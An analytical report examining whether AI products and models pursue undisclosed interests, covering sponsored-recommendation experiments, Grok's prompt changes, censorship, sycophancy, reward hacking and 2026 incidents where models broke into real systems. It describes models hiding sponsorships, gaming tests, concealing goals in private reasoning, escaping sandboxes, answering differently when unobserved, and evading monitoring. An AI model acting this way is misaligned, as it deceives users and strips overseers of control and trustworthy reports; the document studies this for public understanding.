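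News reports offer another kind of feedback, but they are a skewed sample because newspapers are far more likely to cover a company that misleads its users than one that doesn't. Readers' reactions may add to the skew. *Vulnerability or resilience?* summarises research, including early work on local nuclear power plants, showing that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. Someone who learns about chatbots mainly from scandals could overestimate how often chatbots steer people, even if every report is true.

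### When advisers disclose their interest

Telling users about a company's interest so that they can adjust for it can make things worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment in which 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in detail. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds. Advisers examined it closely and gave each estimator a written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a notice in large type under the suggestion disclosed that incentive to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

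| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no notice | Adviser gains from high guesses, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

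Advisers inflated their suggestions about twice as much with the notice as without it. Estimators discounted the advice slightly more, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. Their average guess was close to the true average, but their individual guesses were so scattered that they made larger errors. The drop in their earnings was of borderline statistical significance.

Cain points out that students in this experiment generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them towards the truth. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates when they didn't disclose the incentive, and about $52,000 above when they had to disclose it to the estimator in writing. Disclosure made estimators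 more sceptical, and they took about $26,000 off the advice instead of $11,000. But they still earned only $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 without disclosure, and this time the difference was significant.

Cain and his co-authors give two reasons why advisers got worse. Advisers expected the estimator to discount what they said, so they exaggerated to compensate. They also felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The estimators found it hard to ignore a number once they had seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Seeing the figure shifted their answers towards it, and telling them it came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference.

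The original team examined its two explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure backfires, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is fair for chatbots, whose users rarely catch them in an obvious lie.

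By contrast, the warning display in Smith and colleagues' experiment greatly weakened a manipulative chatbot's influence. The two findings are compatible because Cain expects disclosure to help when people know how much to discount the advice, and they can judge that better from a display that names particular tactics than from a notice saying only that the adviser has a stake.

It isn't clear how much of the harm would carry over to a chatbot that labels its sponsored recommendations. The model may have no guilt that a label could relieve, although the people who write its instructions might. Dunning and his co-authors note that clients find it harder to reject advice after a financial adviser discloses a conflict of interest, because rejecting it would seem to question the adviser's sincerity. Users may worry less about offending a program. But a company could compensate for a label more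 effectively than the students did, by measuring how millions of users respond and rewording the recommendations until sales recover.

People can be too cynical about strangers and still discount biased advice too little, because a general opinion of other people is a different judgement from how far to discount a specific piece of advice. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected. The buyer may likewise think badly of AI companies but make an exception for the chatbot she uses every day.

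### From people to companies

Most of these experiments measured what individuals think of other individuals. Heath's students misjudged Citibank's staff, but their mistake is little evidence of whether Citibank itself was pursuing profit. A company can choose which version of a chatbot to release based on how much it sells, even if every engineer cares mainly about doing good work. A buyer who thinks the engineers are greedy is probably mistaken, but could still be right to suspect that the chatbot's recommendations are shaped by sales.

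Acting in a group also seems to make people more selfish. Cain reviews experiments in which groups that discussed whether to cooperate with another group cooperated much less than individuals facing similar choices. In bargaining games where one side proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, groups offered less than individuals did. These were small laboratory groups without a firm's lawyers, regulators or reputation to restrain them, so the results are only a rough guide to how a company behaves. People overestimate lying by 13.6 points, but these experiments suggest that the buyer shouldn't simply subtract that figure from her suspicion of a company.

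People may also be imagining the wrong kind of misconduct. According to Cain, most think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, but considerable research suggests that the resulting bias is more often unintentional. Staff who sincerely believe a sponsor's kettle is good might recommend it too favourably without anyone deciding to mislead customers. Someone looking for a conspiracy could miss this bias, and could take the staff's sincerity as proof that nothing is wrong.

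A company's declared ideals can increase suspicion. In 2014 George Newman and Daylian Cain reported that people judge someone with both charitable and commercial motives as less ethical than someone with only commercial ones. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reproduced this effect, known as tainted altruism. If people judge firms in the same way, an AI company that says it exists to benefit humanity and also sells advertising may attract more disapproval than one that admits it only wants money. That disapproval would not be evidence that its chatbot is steering anyone. Secrecy may also add to suspicion, since a research digest from the British Psychological Society reports that people expect more misrepresentation from authorities with access to hidden information.

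A researcher would need a true measure of AI companies' self-interest to say that the public overestimates it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning could count the strangers who shared the money, but no similar count exists for checking the Americans who told Morning Consult that AI companies put profit before the public good. Checking suspicions about a model's own goals would be even harder, because nothing these psychologists measured, from pay to credit for winning at darts, indicates what goals training might have produced.

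## Have AI products served interests their users were not told about?

The public has no direct measure of AI companies' self-interest, but it can look at what their products have done. Several products have served an interest their users didn't know about, and in most cases it is fairly clear who found out and how the company replied. None of the best-documented cases quite matches the kettle buyer's worry that a popular chatbot secretly changes its advice because a manufacturer has paid.

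### Advertisements beside the answer, or inside it

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to American adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier advertisements. It labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. It also promises that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the programme had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

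An advertisement that users can recognise serves the company, but it isn't a hidden goal. The promise about the answers matters more to the buyer, who can't check it. OpenAI has a strong motive to find new income. Shortly before the test began, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT* reported that the company had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, against annualised revenue of about $20 billion. In March OpenAI announced that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence that they don't affect the answers, because people would go on trusting a chatbot if they hadn't noticed it steering them.

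Companies keep adding advertisements in more places. Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing an ad format that appears while ChatGPT is still processing a request. In *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, Rijo (2026) found four sponsored placements in a single answer from AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

An experiment shows what could happen if a company let sponsors influence the answers themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. Some used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take one about 20% of the time.

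| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

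Arguing for sponsored books increased their sales much more than showing them first, which made little difference. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements separate from answers therefore matters a great deal, if the company keeps it. Labels would be a poor substitute, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was small enough to be chance. The chatbot that hid its intentions sold fewer sponsored books than the one that didn't, but it still sold almost twice as many as the search engine, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

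The experiment doesn't show that readers ended up with worse books, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. After revealing the sponsorship, they again offered readers a dollar in place of the book. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade, but a much milder instruction may be enough to make a model favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested prioritising those airlines but left the choice to the model. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though an equivalent flight cost little more than half as much. Grok 4.1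 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the customer had asked to book with a particular airline. When the models suggested a sponsored alternative, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 failed to mention it 89% of the time. The researchers had asked the models to favour some airlines, but not to hide the reason. A travel company could therefore end up hiding advertising from its customers without anyone there having decided to do so.

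*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the flight test on two OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. The team also told the models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. Payday loans came up in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 from the open-weight models. The team counted these replies by keyword search, so the totals may include some warnings against such loans. After reading 30 replies, they put that error below 2%, but by the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 replies is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

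The same team found that when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the open-weight models' rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. A kettle buyer can make the same request, but the test covered only flights, and a table won't help if the chatbot leaves out the best kettle.

Figures like these depend on details that readers rarely see. Maier and colleagues' first attempt produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%, because the program grading the replies reached its length limit while reasoning, before it gave a verdict. Anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that models almost never favour sponsors.

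### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open to view, and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk had no part in it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users complained.

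On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, with documenting it first. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Chatbots can invent accounts of their own instructions, so this reply alone is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed that somebody had changed the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had bypassed the review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

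If xAI's explanations are true, insiders planted these goals, but the goals were the company's if someone in charge wanted the changes. Musk had a motive, since he had accused South African leaders of promoting genocide against white people. But the chatbot raised the subject even under a photograph of a dog, which a company trying to influence opinion discreetly probably wouldn't want. This clumsiness suggests that the changes were made in haste, but it is weak evidence of who ordered them.

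Grok's earlier answers may not have returned when the prompt was restored. The Decoder reports that in April, long after the February line was removed, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, and suggests that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. When someone called for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The Decoder's explanation is plausible but unproven, since ordinary retraining can also soften a model's answers.

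In July xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. Nobody called this change unauthorised, and users could read it themselves.

Later that week, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning showed a search of Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides.

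Willison found nothing in the system prompt about consulting Musk. His best guess was that the model had connected the fact that xAI built it with the fact that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The company added an instruction to reason independently and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

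Of all the Grok episodes, this one looked most like the result of a secret order to serve the owner. Someone who saw only the searches could reasonably have suspected xAI of writing such an order, but the behaviour was probably an accident. Users were still right that the answers leaned towards Musk's views and that nobody had told them about this.

### What Chinese models leave out

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The government's aim is therefore public, but a British user who asks a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square massacre may never have heard of the rules, and information can be left out of the answer without any notice to the user.

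The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible risks to developers and consumers.

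In a separate evaluation, CAISI asked the same models questions in several languages. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. One of DeepSeek's models scored about the same in Chinese.

Comparing languages is like the test that changes only which kettle manufacturer pays. Simple incompetence would not favour one political party, or do so mainly in one language. But part of the gap could be a bias that the model picked up from its training text without any goal behind it, because writing in Chinese passes through censorship before a model learns from it. The legal duty makes deliberate filtering likely as well, and these scores can't show how much each contributes.

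CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, which is a reason to want its results confirmed elsewhere. That interest matters less than usual because Kimi and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so sceptics can ask the same models the same questions. The scores are for models from 2025, and NIST lists more recent evaluations, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

### Flattery and long goodbyes

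A product can serve its maker's interests without being instructed to if the company trains it on a measure that matters to its business, such as how much people like the answers. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users complained that it had started to praise almost anything they wrote, including obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

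OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the flattery to several changes that each looked harmless. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. On this account, OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but it had chosen to reward users' approval and to give the trial results more weight than its testers' concerns.

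The makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to six popular apps. The chatbots answered roughly two in five with a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In follow-up experiments, such replies prolonged conversations considerably, and people stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment.

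Counting farewells can't show whether the developers asked for these tactics, rewarded long conversations in training, or merely left in place what the model had learned from fiction about clingy lovers. However, one of the six apps, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics. A companion chatbot can evidently work without them, so the other developers could at least have noticed and removed them.

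Researchers have also tested whether models favour their own output or their makers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models acting as judges scored their own writing above other writing that people considered equally good. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models from five companies for six manipulative patterns, including promoting the maker's own products and encouraging the user to stay. The patterns appeared in about 48% of conversations overall. The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit this behaviour, so it would be rarer in everyday use. They also used language models as graders, which may have been lenient towards related models.

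Self-preference is also a problem for developers, who use models to help assess other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes a self-preference test among its checks on how far to trust the company's own safety assessment. This research has little bearing on chatbots' recommendations for ordinary products such as kettles, but it is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot for advice about which chatbot to subscribe to.

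### Weaker answers for AI researchers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card for Fable 5, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to one paragraph in the original version, when software detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Anthropic would intervene to make Fable's answer less effective. The intervention would be "not visible to the user".

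In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) notes that Anthropic sent questions about cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model and notified the user. AI researchers, however, would have received deliberately weakened answers with no notice.

Critics found the paragraph within hours and called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had announced that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The card's changelog, dated 11 June, records that an earlier version described different safeguards. According to the revised text, users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when an older Opus model answers in Fable's place. Programmers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal with a reason unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

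*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests. This is a real advantage, but hiding the safeguard meant that users did not know which answers to discount.

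The motive for the restriction itself is harder to establish. In the card, Anthropic expresses concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The card also notes that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks Anthropic's terms, and one of its headings still refers to "competitive use safeguards". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the same research while sabotaging others who tried. A company could want this restriction for reasons of either safety or competition, so the restriction is little evidence of which concern came first.

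Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that share applied evenly to conversations, someone who had 500 of them would have about a 14% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.9997^500), and would probably take the result for an ordinary mediocre answer. AI developers would encounter it far more often. The critics learned of the policy by reading about it. Anthropic dropped it before anyone could find out whether the critics would have detected it by using the model.

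### How common is it?

The cases differ in whether anyone intended the behaviour and in how much users could have known.

| Case | Did anyone intend it? | Were users told? | Who brought it to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in ChatGPT, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by labels | OpenAI |
| Weaker answers from Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Only in the system card | Anthropic, then readers of the card |
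| Grok told to assume media bias, July 2025 | Yes | Only in the system prompt | Users |
| Grok told to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Yes, but xAI says it hadn't approved | Only in the system prompt | Users |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Yes, but xAI says it hadn't approved | No | Users and a journalist |
| Political censorship in Chinese models | Probably, at least in part | The rules are public, but answers needn't mention them | Users, then government evaluators |
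| Flattery from GPT-4o, April 2025 | No, a by-product of rewarding approval | No | Users |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's views, July 2025 | Probably not | No | Users |
| Companion apps resisting goodbyes, 2025 | Unclear | No | Researchers |

Only the "white genocide" episode was clearly both deliberate and concealed, and xAI blames an unauthorised change for it. The table is still weak evidence that companies seldom deceive their users on purpose, because users discovered most of these cases, and users notice behaviour that is frequent, crude or written down somewhere. Most users would not have noticed what Salvi and colleagues' subtle chatbot was doing. Grok appears four times partly because people could read its prompt and watch it answer strangers in public. A company with a secret prompt and private conversations could have done the same things without appearing in the table.

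The selection also works in the other direction, because nobody keeps a list of the products that someone examined and found clean. Nine cases would be alarming among 20 products but not among 20,000. Without knowing how many products were examined, we can't estimate the share of all AI products that serve an undisclosed interest.

The sponsorship experiments measure how often a model favours a sponsor when told to, but they don't show how often companies give that instruction, which the buyer also needs to know. Suppose the models behind shopping assistants complied 47% of the time, as Maier and colleagues' open-weight models did. If 2% of assistants had such an instruction, about 1% of recommendations would favour a sponsor because of it. If 40% had one, the figure would be about 19%, and the experiments are equally consistent with both scenarios.

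For a few narrower groups of products, researchers started from a list of products and counted cases. Five of the six companion apps used manipulative farewells, so someone who downloads a popular one can reasonably expect it to pressure them to stay at some point when they say goodbye. Someone who asks Kimi about Chinese politics in Chinese can expect the party's view fairly often. The kettle buyer has no such figure. She knows that large companies have changed answers without telling users, and that most models will favour a sponsor if instructed to, but she doesn't know how many companies offering AI advice have given that instruction.

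## Do AI models pursue hidden goals of their own?

The travel assistants favoured sponsored flights because researchers had told them to. A model with its own goal would pursue it without being told. Researchers have produced models with something like goals of their own in the laboratory. In 2026, several ordinary models also did real damage that nobody had asked for, although they seem to have done it while trying to complete the tasks they were given.

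### How training can miss its target

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and the score only approximates what the developers want. Suppose a company trains a model to write software by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can pass by writing a program that works or one that merely returns the answers the tests check for. Both earn the same reward, so training strengthens both behaviors. Researchers call the second one reward hacking.

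Forbes Australia quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. But for this to lead to a takeover, a model would also have to carry the habit into real work, develop it into an aim that it pursued consistently, and get past the people and programs watching it.

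Even sceptics accept that AI models could in principle pursue hidden goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise much of the evidence that models already scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. But they agree that badly specified rewards can produce unwanted behaviour, and that models could imitate the human plots to deceive people and gain power that fill their training text. Models also set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For example, an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as writing text, may decide for itself to download software it needs for a programming job.

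In an assessment last updated on 10 September 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models cut corners in training. Its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint, reasoned its way around it and then broke it in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% towards the end. In 42% of those cases, it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. In another 16%, it gave the answer it thought the answer key contained, even when it had worked out a different one. On one occasion, it had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that this was only a practice environment.

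Mythos 5 was right about the practice environment, and the falling rate suggests that the rewards weren't steadily encouraging this behaviour. Anthropic looked for a single cause and did not find one. Still, a habit of treating rules as optional whenever nobody seems to be checking is unwelcome in a program that may one day be given the kettle buyer's own card.

### Models that learned to cheat

In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, a model that had learned to cheat on tests gave reassuring answers about its goals but contradicted them in its private reasoning, the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer and that users often don't see. This is the laboratory result closest to what a suspicious member of the public imagines, because the model had an unwanted aim and concealed it. The researchers had set out to study what a habit of cheating leads to,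 so the result shows what training can produce, but not that the models on sale are like this.

A later experiment by Anthropic included the comparison needed to tell the two apart. The company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, one of its commercial models, on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. It then gave the variant and eight ordinary models a simulated security exercise that they could not complete honestly. The exercise copied parts of an earlier incident at OpenAI that ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did.

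The ordinary Opus 4.8 was one of the eight, so the extra training probably caused the difference. The margin of error on the 38% is about 26% to 52%, which suggests around 50 runs. If each ordinary model also had 50 runs, the rule of three implies that its true rate is below about 6%. That is reassuring about this particular attack, but ordinary models had already done serious harm in other circumstances.

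### The security tests of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are saved records of what a model wrote and did. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and elsewhere. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

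In each test, the model had to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that normally block such work, as is standard in these tests. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

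| Model | What it did | How it described the target | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulation | The session ran out of time |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | A replica, until it recognised a real company's name | The model stopped |
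| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied users' data and deleted an account | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The company is judging its own products, and it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and its staff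 for a separate investigation.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. The faulty setup therefore can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover this incident, so its finding that the models had no further goals doesn't apply here.

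### What were the models after?

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because those claims were based only on what Claude had said.

The company changed its mind after a series of replays, in which researchers restarted the model from a point in a saved transcript, altered something and watched what it did next. In one set, they restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation,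 weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the transcript, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise real systems, but stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan.

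When the researchers added an explicit statement to the replays that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the named systems made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

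A model with a secret aim, such as making money or spreading copies of itself, would probably have taken opportunities that did nothing for the exercise and been reluctant to quit. Mythos 5 did look for money, but only to pay for something its plan required. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit as soon as it found the task was impossible, and seven more times after that, but the quit command didn't work. The research model had no quit command, but when the researchers replayed its run with one added, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 responded little to further evidence that its target was a real business, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction cut it to zero.

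All this fits models that were trying too hard to finish an assignment. The evidence about Mythos 5's honesty is more troubling. When the researchers asked whether its actions could be doing real harm, 13% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, compared with 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The model also contradicted itself when pressed, and tools that try to interpret the numbers inside it gave weak signs of doubts it hadn't expressed. A secret goal would explain why its answers varied with the expected reader, but so would training that rewarded confident answers. Nothing in the replays indicates what the secret goal would be.

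The research model decided to stop in the original run, but in replays from the moment it recognised the company's name, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript would have wrongly concluded that it reliably backs off from real victims.

### Would newer models do the same?

Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built simulated versions in which the task could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But it was only 22% for the older Opus 4.7, so age alone doesn't explain the gap.

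The percentages are probably higher than they would be in real work, because another AI system ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and few real assignments are impossible to complete within the rules. The two newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. But if a model becomes reckless whenever it decides that nothing is real, its safety depends on how well it can tell, and Mythos 5 had wrongly written that its environment was fake when it was on the real internet.

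A second set of scenarios covered ordinary programming and data work, but a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Models can therefore show this fault even when no one has told them to hack.

Mythos 5 did so badly partly because of a choice Anthropic made. The company had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic expected customers to agree, so it released that version. It now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. The company and the model share the blame, because Anthropic's interest in a product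 people would like helped a reckless model get released, even though nobody chose recklessness as a goal.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, as very low but not fully negligible. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic gave much the same rating and said it did not believe its best model had "dangerous coherent goals". Anthropic kept the rating in a later update but described the risk as higher than before, having seen models misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

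In August the rating rose to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz quotes a more cautious explanation from the report, that Anthropic's detailed arguments still supported "very low" but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The two accounts are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to be less certain.

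The August report estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains the argument step by step. The kinds of misalignment already observed, for instance, are highly likely to occur, but the company expects them to do little catastrophic harm because the models seem to have no goal beyond doing well at the task. Severe, widespread misalignment that is still undiscovered would do much more harm, but the company thinks it very unlikely.

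Much of this depends on the claim that the models are not yet good at evading Anthropic's monitoring. If they were, the fact that nobody had seen a severe hidden goal would be poor evidence that none existed. Mowshowitz accepts that the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it weren't. As he points out, the company's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and it didn't realise until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, even though the models weren't trying to hide.

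The rating is also limited to catastrophes, so it could stay the same even if a model nudged millions of people towards buying a slightly worse product.

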